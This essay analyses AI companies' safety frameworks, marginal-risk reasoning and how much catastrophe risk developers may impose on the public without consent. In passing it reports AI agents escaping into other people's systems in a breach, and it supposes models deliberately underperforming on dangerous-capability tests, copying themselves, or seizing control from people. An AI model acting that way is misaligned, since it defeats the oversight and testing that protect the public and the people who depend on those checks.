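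Most likely, OpenAI's decisions about training followed the evidence of danger fairly closely, while its openness with the people affected improved mostly after the Medicare case became public. Its policy proposals suggest that competition also matters. In an essay of 30 November, the company called for shared standards so that more cautious developers would not be at a competitive disadvantage.

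OpenAI's conduct before July would be more revealing, because there was much less publicity then. Bonta blames the Hugging Face breach on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs that its agents were escaping. If staff missed the signs, their monitoring was poor, and either view could still be right. If managers knew that agents were getting into other people's systems and kept testing, OpenAI became cautious only when the public found out.

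## Company safety frameworks: how much risk is acceptable, and compared with what

OpenAI justified releasing Astra with the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which comes from its safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which abilities trigger which safeguards and who approves a release. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and by late 2025 twelve AI companies had one. Most of the people who would die in the disasters these frameworks cover would have had nothing to do with the model, so the frameworks are the closest thing to a public record of how much risk developers are prepared to impose on others.

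### From a test result to a release

A framework starts from a harm, such as a deliberately caused epidemic. Staff work out how a model could contribute, such as by giving a small group advice that would otherwise require a specialist. They then set a capability threshold at the point where that help becomes dangerous. Staff test models with exam questions and harmless practice tasks, because letting people build a weapon would be unsafe. If the results suggest that the model has reached the threshold, a review like OpenAI's follows, and somebody decides whether the remaining risk is low enough.

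*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on industries such as nuclear power and aviation to describe how the last step should work. The company states in advance the highest probability it will accept for a harm of a given severity, a risk acceptance criterion that the paper calls a risk tolerance. The company then uses this limit to work out how strong its safeguards must be once a model shows a particular ability. If it can't make them that strong, it pauses.

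Suppose a developer estimates that 200 groups a year would try to start an epidemic with its model's help, and that each would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of success without safeguards. The risk of an epidemic would then be about 2% a year. Safeguards that stop 95% of the groups would reduce it to 0.1%. If the company's limit is 0.01%, it can't release the model until the safeguards stop 99.5%. Without a stated limit, its staff could use the same estimates to approve the release at 95%, or at 80%, and call the remaining risk acceptable.

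Real developers can seldom estimate such numbers with confidence, so they rely on structured argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) on a series of claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment does exist, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

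*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts how two international standards define risk. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could follow the general standard carefully and still treat an injured outsider mainly as a threat to its own reputation. The developers' frameworks are closer to the safety standard, since they start from mass harm to the public.

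### Which harms count

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns are current to late 2025, and OpenAI has been revising its framework since then.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
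| Dangers with a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that could undermine human control |
| Standard for going ahead | Benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Safety case is adequate |
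| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Executives | An internal governance body |
| Effect of less careful rivals | Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its strictest standards alone | OpenAI may relax safeguards, on conditions | Use of some safeguards may depend on other developers |

These frameworks all set high thresholds for harm. Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" for threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons covers events at least as bad as COVID-19.

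The frameworks therefore do not cover most of the outsiders in the earlier cases, including the people in Grok's pictures and the staff who run the Medicare portal. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, which is probably why it did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects, but a usage policy mainly restricts customers. xAI's usage policy forbade sexual images of children, and the company still launched the image editor.

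Outsiders get some protection from smaller harms as a by-product. A classifier that stops an attack on a power grid will also stop many attacks on hospitals. But small harms can't trigger the safeguard, no matter how many there are.

Developers also use baselines to decide which harms to consider. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, it goes beyond what people could do with existing tools and the harm would be sudden or irreversible. This leaves out slow damage and most ordinary fraud. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, and Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, apply similar reasoning to models with downloadable weights. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) leaves out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes this risk worse than a proprietary release would. That may be a sensible way to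 study openness, but it doesn't help people harmed by a loss of control that a proprietary model would have been just as dangerous.

In deciding whether to go ahead, Anthropic aims to ensure that its models' benefits to the world at large exceed their harms. This is close to giving outsiders equal weight, but it lets a large benefit to users offset harm to people who get none of that benefit. As with the hypothetical driverless fleet that endangers cyclists, the overall outcome can improve while one group ends up worse off.

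### How the limits became relative

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its May 2025 version, set an absolute limit on paper. The company promised not to train or release models unless its safeguards kept the risk at acceptable levels. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little risk.

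OpenAI put a similar exception in the main text of its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI did not rely on this clause in its published case for releasing Astra.

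Google DeepMind's 2025 text is less specific. It says some safeguards are valuable to society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and warns that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the company's strictest standards conditional as a general rule and dropped its promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

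Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the models would not make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security good enough to stop most of these attackers from stealing the model weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply at least its existing level of protection to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

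Anthropic did keep some commitments that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it loses its lead.
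- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is level with its rivals and just one of them is careless. Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it worried that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but under the new rules one such developer is enough to free Anthropic from its strongest commitments.

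None of the next four versions, the last effective on 8 July 2026, restored the old promise. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and in July it added that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the commitments don't cover. These statements have some value, but outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a pause that is optional. Another April update was more useful to them because it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

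The July version also changed the threshold for automated AI research. Broadly, a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said the threshold would not be crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them.

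Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold anyway. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company bases this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. The research organisation METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

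Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have needed stronger safeguards before Anthropic could proceed. The new policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its relevant competitors are demonstrably careful. Anthropic probably isn't clearly ahead, since OpenAI is level or close behind, and it would be hard to show that all relevant competitors are careful. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic still plans to monitor its own research more closely and get outside review.

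*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, cautiously welcomes the rewrite. GovAI worries that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. On this view, an unconditional promise that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure offered outsiders less than it appeared to. But Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start, and people who relied on the earlier one had good reason to believe Anthropic would do what it promised.

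### The case for counting marginal risk

Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

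A developer can do more harm than good by withdrawing its model when its rivals don't withdraw theirs. Suppose a cautious developer has 100 million users and its model leads to one serious misuse per million users, while a careless rival's model leads to three. If the cautious developer withdraws its model and all its users switch to the rival, the number of serious misuses among them rises from 100 to 300. In this case, a developer that gave outsiders equal weight would stay in the market.

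Anthropic's chief executive makes a broader version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He also argues that a careful company can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company.

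How far this justifies continuing depends on how rivals respond, and Anthropic's position on that is in some tension with itself. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He thinks these effects are very strong, which would mean that a company acting alone can change a good deal. That is compatible with the case for continuing if rivals copy cheap safeguards but ignore expensive pauses. The events of 2026 fit this explanation reasonably well. OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but there is less evidence that any developer has paused because another one did.

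Acting alone can also help without changing what rivals do, as it did when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

The argument is therefore consistent with full concern for outsiders, but it also supports what a company that cared only about revenue would want to do. Experimenters have studied the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway, which is easy for a developer to believe. Applying the argument to benefits as well as harms would be one sign that a developer is sincere.

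Anthropic has put some checks on its use of the argument that its marginal risk is small. In its Risk Reports, it must acknowledge significant absolute risk even if it adds little to it. When it relies partly on marginal risk in a dangerous industry, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and inform them afterwards. These rules make it harder for the company to use the argument as an excuse without being noticed, but the policy doesn't specify who judges whether a role is "major".

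A law could remove much of the problem by binding every developer it covers. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and slow progress at the frontier. Developers could then much less easily argue that a release adds little to the risk their competitors already create, except when those competitors are in countries without such a law.

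### How the baseline moves

The main objection to the marginal approach is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe from AI is 1% a year, and every developer follows a rule that a release may raise the existing risk by no more than a tenth. Because the increases compound, the risk after 20 releases could reach 1% × 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7% a year. The table compares this rule with two that use a fixed baseline.

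| Number of releases | Each may add a tenth of the existing risk | Each may add a tenth of the original risk | All together may add a tenth of the original risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

An annual catastrophe risk of 1% gives a chance of just under 10% of at least one catastrophe in a decade, and an annual risk of 6.7% raises that chance to about half. Six developers that each released a model every four months would together make 20 releases in a little over a year.

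A fixed baseline for each release slows the increase but doesn't stop it. Only the last rule stops it, and no developer can apply that rule alone, because someone has to divide a total allowance among competitors.

The example is deliberately simple. Many releases replace older models instead of adding to them, and some help defenders more than attackers. An attacker who can already use one unguarded model may gain almost nothing from a second. The risk can also fall when software makers repair flaws or a developer withdraws a model it runs on its own servers.

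Downloadable weights are the exception. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out, so any risk the release adds to the baseline is hard to remove. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious triggers for evaluating dangerous abilities before release.

OpenAI's conditions would also slow the process. If the company always keeps its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, it can weaken them only towards that rival's level. But the same safeguards may leave more risk as models become more capable, and the word "meaningfully" is vague enough to allow many small increases in risk.

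Some thresholds, including OpenAI's biological one, already have fixed baselines. Anthropic assesses how much a model helps with new weapons by comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A developer therefore can't argue that its model is below these thresholds merely because a rival's new model is just as capable. It can still use the rival's conduct to justify weaker safeguards once its own model has crossed a threshold.

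### Limits set by public bodies

Some regulators in older industries have put numbers on how much risk they allow. British regulators treat a nuclear plant as unacceptable if it gives someone living nearby more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident. Below one in a million, they regard the risk as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth. This amounts to setting w above 1 in the decision rule, because the operator must sometimes spend more on preventing harm than the harm would cost.

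Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the upper limit on a worker's annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000. The limit for the public is ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them, so the regulator gives more weight to risks to outsiders than to workers. An operator also can't defend a dangerous plant by pointing out that a neighbouring one is worse.

Aviation regulators require that each possible catastrophic failure be expected less than once per billion flight hours. They derived this limit from the safety record of the time. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these were caused by failures in the aircraft's systems, so regulators set a target for new designs of one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them.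 Aviation regulators thus also started from a baseline, but they kept it fixed and used it to limit the total risk from these failures.

The nuclear figures refer to one person's risk, so applying them to AI takes some care. If an AI catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 1% of the population, each person's annual risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is the British limit. But everyone would be exposed to the same event, and the Health and Safety Executive has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of it happening is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The hypothetical catastrophe would be 50 times as likely as that and would kill millions.

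Developers can fairly reply that engineers know much more about how pumps and valves fail than anyone knows about how AI systems fail. An AI developer that claimed a risk of one in a million could not show it was right, and a false number might reassure people more than an honest rating of "low". However, a company can decide how much risk it will accept before it knows how to measure that risk. If its limit is 1 in 10,000 and its best estimate ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, it can conclude that it doesn't yet know enough to go ahead.

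### What the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They drew up 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs that process, then graded each framework on each criterion with supporting quotations. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance. The frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no limit still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that limit or notice when it gets weaker. They also found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across companies.

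The scores are low partly because the criteria are strict. They come from an earlier proposal that adapts practices other industries developed over decades. One of the authors led that proposal, and most of them work for SaferAI, a non-profit. Grading also involves judgement, and a company may behave better or worse than its written policy. But the strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

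The finding on risk tolerance depends less on the weighting, because readers can check whether a document contains a limit. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, written after the scoring, still has no numerical limit. It recommends a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Some people have said what risk of extinction they would personally accept, but these statements don't bind a company.

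Legislation may discourage companies from stating more precise risk limits. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Prosecutors would find it much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate" than a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year. If lawmakers want a limit that protects outsiders, they will probably have to set it themselves, as they did for nuclear plants, or at least require every developer to state one.

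## GPT-5 and consent to a shared risk of catastrophe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't state in their frameworks how large a chance of killing everyone they would accept. The day before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asked in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* whether a company may take any such chance without permission. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI could seize control from people and perhaps kill them all. GPT-5 did neither, but his question also applies to every more capable model released since.

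He begins by asking you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, but nearly everyone would refuse because the jump carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström sees three main differences between this driver and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and thinks they all give Altman more reason for restraint. First, nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. Second, much more is at stake with AI, both in the 8 billion lives at risk and in the usefulness of the product. Third, unlike Altman, the driver asks his passengers first. The third difference is the most convincing. The lack of a reliable probability may or may not be a reason for restraint, because the risk from GPT-5 may have been so small that nobody needed to worry about it, and Häggström accepts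 that some risks are that small.

### A small chance of killing everyone

If GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which Häggström considers a great many for one product. He doesn't treat this calculation as conclusive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that 10¹⁶ people might live in the future, and counting them would raise the expected loss to 10 billion lives. Häggström leaves future people out of his argument because he thinks the danger to those alive today is reason enough to act.

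The calculation also has to include the benefits. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly what American regulators assume, the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk amount to $80 billion. If 800 million people used GPT-5, an average benefit of $100 each would match that. At a risk of one in 10,000, each user would have to gain $10,000. A developer that gave everyone equal weight could therefore release the model at the lower risk but probably not at the higher one, and in August 2025 nobody could say with confidence which figure was closer to the truth.

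A risk that seems tolerable for one model can become intolerable over many releases. If every release carries a separate 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Häggström points out that whoever accepts 2% for GPT-5 would presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

The total risk would be lower if the risks overlap, for example because they all depend on whether today's training methods produce models that eventually turn against people. It would be higher if the risk grows as models become more capable. Knowing that everyone survived GPT-5 is little help in choosing between these possibilities, because even at a 2% risk per release, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving ten releases.

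Häggström finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but that further work was highly desirable. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 similarly concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that this needed more research. The decisions to go ahead with the test and to release GPT-4 may both have been reasonable, but in each case insiders decided for everyone else how much doubt was acceptable.

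### Why people would take a risk that includes themselves

Cruise's executives were in no danger from their own cars when they decided to keep them on the road, but if an AI system killed everyone, Altman and his family would die too. Giving little weight to other people's lives is therefore a less obvious explanation for taking this risk than for taking most others.

Selfishness remains a possible motive for taking a risk that the developer shares, especially when the risk is small. An executive who values his own life at $10 million would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone who valued all 8 billion lives equally would pay $80 billion to remove the same chance for everybody. A selfish executive who shares the danger has reason to protect only his own life, so he would spend far too little on safety. Selfishness is a less likely motive when the risk is 10%, because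 few selfish people would accept those odds for money, least of all if they were already rich.

Häggström rejects the idea that the leading executives are unaware of the danger. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk at 10 to 25%. In 2023, both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But these remarks concern advanced AI in general, so Altman could have meant them and still thought GPT-5 harmless.

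Some people doubt that he meant it. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court* accuses OpenAI of using such scenarios to build its brand, then trying to keep an expert from testifying about them in Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, the judge barred the expert from discussing extinction before the jury. But a company's legal tactics are poor evidence of what its chief executive believes.

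If the executives do believe the risk is substantial, at least four things could explain why they carry on, other than caring less about other people's lives than their own.

One reason developers may accept a risk that others would refuse is that they expect a larger share of the gains. Executives and investors can make a fortune from a successful model, while most people get a somewhat better chatbot or nothing. Two equally selfish people can therefore disagree about whether the same risk is worth taking. The gain needn't be money. In his later essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström guesses that Amodei is driven more by glory and ambition than by commercial incentives, though he bases this on little more than the tone of Amodei's writing. This explanation still involves some neglect of others, because a developer who gave everyone's interests equal weight would notice that most people gain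 less from the gamble.

They may also be more confident than everyone else that they can control what they build. Häggström thinks the tests developers run before a release can't justify much confidence. Testers can try only a fraction of the situations a model will meet, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Testing could itself be dangerous, because it gives staff access to a model that may be good at manipulating people. He grants that no model has yet caused a society-wide disaster, but attributes this mostly to the models' limited abilities. An executive who overrates the tests may release a risky model despite caring about outsiders as much as anyone does.

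Häggström doesn't mention a third possibility, that people who run AI companies tolerate more risk than most people do. Founding a company that will probably fail appeals to people who like taking risks. Such a person might value every life equally and still make the mistake of applying his own risk tolerance to everyone, choosing a gamble that most of the people affected would turn down.

The fourth explanation is that developers believe they are in a race. Häggström distinguishes two such beliefs, that somebody else will build the technology anyway and that it is better for humanity if one's own company builds it first. The second has a long history in the industry. Distrust of DeepMind helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI helped to motivate the founding of Anthropic and xAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*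 (2025) reports that Musk has indicated he takes part because he believes superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive even without him.

Suppose an executive puts the chance of extinction at 10% if his company stays out and 9% if it takes part. He will take part whether he cares about everyone or only himself, so we can't infer w from his decision. A better test is whether he supports limits that would also bind his rivals. The evidence is mixed. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) notes that neither Altman nor Amodei joined the roughly 800 people who called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. By late 2026, however, Amodei was proposing laws to slow development and OpenAI was asking for shared standards.

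eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* describes a RAND model from December 2025 of the collective action problem that Anthropic cites in its safety framework. In the model, incentives favour acceleration until the competitors have some way to coordinate. This makes the race a believable explanation, but Häggström warns that an explanation is not automatically an excuse.

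### What consent could mean

Even a developer that gave everyone equal weight and estimated the risk correctly would be imposing it on people who had not agreed to it. A surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation, and the patient can refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has shown why this rule is hard to apply to large projects. If everyone affected can refuse, one person can stop any dam or airport, but if individuals can't opt out, he thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

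Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his later essay, he says a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

It is reasonable to want consent from everyone who shares a risk of catastrophe, but it is hard to get. The leading American developers answer to a government that represents about 4% of the world's people, and there is no way to hold a vote among the rest. Governments could agree on a treaty, though some of them don't represent their own citizens. A majority can also impose a risk on a minority that gains little from it. This is less unfair for extinction than for most risks, because the majority would die too, but the minority still has no choice.

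Voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to. Voting on every model would be impractical, and a single vote in favour of AI would let developers take whatever risks they chose. The most workable arrangement might be for legislatures to limit the total risk and for a regulator to decide how much of it each release may use. That would also address the way risks add up across releases.

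Informing voters is even harder when experts disagree so widely. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after about an hour of talk and discussion. The speaker was Soares himself, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, but the result suggests that a newly informed public's consent could depend a good deal on who informed it.

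A patient's signature records that person's own agreement to a risk, which collective consent can't do for everyone affected. Collective consent can still give the decision to someone who answers to the public, as a permit for driverless cars does. No American law required OpenAI to get a similar permit for GPT-5.

### Voluntary and involuntary risks

Engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, tried to work out from people's behaviour how much risk they accept. He compared death rates from activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electricity with rough estimates of each activity's monetary value to people. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary risks with the same benefit.

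If that is roughly right, a developer who asks "would I take this risk?" may set the limit on acceptable risk 1,000 times too high, because the developer has chosen the risk while almost everyone else has it imposed on them.

Later critics gave good reasons to distrust the exact figure. Starr assumed that people know the risks they live with and could have avoided them, but a high death rate may persist because the people exposed to it don't know about it or can't change it. In the 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues began asking people directly about various hazards. They found that attitudes also depended on whether a hazard was unfamiliar, aroused dread or could kill many people at once. Some of the apparent dislike of involuntary risks may therefore be a dislike of these other features. An AI catastrophe would have all of them, so the criticism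 weakens Starr's explanation but doesn't make this risk any easier to accept.

Starr also recommended limits for nuclear power, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes. His upper bound was 1 death per 10,000 people a year, the same as the current British limit for people who live near a plant. His design target was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much to accept.

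Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have ignored this division of labour and set the limits themselves. They agree with Häggström about who should decide, but they call existential risk speculative and think that companies use it, along with talk of an arms race, to justify lower standards for the AI that armed forces and public services already use.

### How much risk would be acceptable

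The expert whose testimony OpenAI tried to block was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. His limit on acceptable extinction risk is one of the strictest. In testimony from December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that people would accept a risk of around 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids. He also argues that if society accepts a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, it should require the yearly chance of human extinction to be at least ten times lower.

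Russell's limit would allow an expected 80 deaths a year worldwide, which is consistent with how governments treat other dangers. But nobody could show that an AI system met the limit, and Russell himself thinks the risk is very hard to quantify. In practice, his limit would rule out more capable systems until somebody found a much better way to prove them safe, which is probably what he wants.

Russell's best-known criticism is of governments. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for them to let private companies gamble with every human life. He is less critical of the executives. He believes each of them wants to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader. If he is right, asking executives to care more about outsiders would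 achieve little.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a far higher limit in 2023. Häggström reports that Aaronson would not halt AI development if the chance that it leads to extinction is below 2%, which he calls his "Faust parameter". He argues that many other things could wipe out humanity, and AI might save it from them. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

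Aaronson's 2% limit covers all of AI development. Spread evenly over 35 releases, it would allow each one a risk of about 1 in 1,700. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. By either estimate, AI already exceeds Aaronson's limit if disempowerment is counted as being as bad as extinction.

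In a model published in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones examines when it is rational to accept a risk of extinction for the sake of economic growth, rather than starting from a limit on that risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises the model as one in which a planner who counts everyone's welfare chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone.

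In one example of such a model, the AI raises everyone's income by 10% a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and incomes stay at their current level when the planner switches it off. People value a year of life at six times a year's income. Running the AI for another year then brings a lasting gain of 10% of income, against an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of income, so the planner continues. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's income, the loss equals the gain and the planner stops. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value.

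| Welfare from each doubling of income | Time until the planner stops | Total chance of extinction by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same as from the last doubling | 40 years | 33% |
| Half as much as from the last | 4.5 years | 4.4% |
| A quarter as much as from the last | 2.4 years | 2.4% |

A modest change in an assumption that economists dispute lowers the acceptable risk from a third to a few per cent. According to Bostrom, the acceptable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also helps people live longer.

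Bostrom builds his own model on longer lives. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers one with a patient deciding whether to have dangerous surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest case, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds in keeping them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching it at a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

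(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

That compares launching now with never launching. When the launch can instead be delayed for safety research, Bostrom finds that the best delay is often zero if the risk is low, and usually less than ten years if it is higher. He leaves out future generations, and warns in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect the overall verdict.

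Häggström objects that most people would not trade their lives for a chance of living to 1,000 on anything like these terms, and that many also care about what happens after they are gone. He argues that launching anyway, on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests, would be paternalism, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

Bostrom's formula also shows that a shared risk can be more in some people's interest than in others'. If success adds 20 years to every life, someone with 20 years left should accept a risk of up to 50%, but a child with 70 years left, who can't vote, should accept only 22%.

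Both models show that someone could give every living person full weight and still accept a risk that horrifies Russell, so a developer's tolerance for high risk does not prove that it gives some people less weight. But these results depend on enormous benefits, such as rapid growth for everyone or centuries of extra life. GPT-5 did not offer such benefits by itself, so the models could justify a substantial risk from its release only if the release brought those benefits much closer.

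### Those who think the risk is overstated

People who think AI can't kill everyone see no risk of extinction to consent to. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Those who agreed also tended to believe that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can simply switch off an AI that behaves badly. Published estimates of the risk range from effectively zero (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

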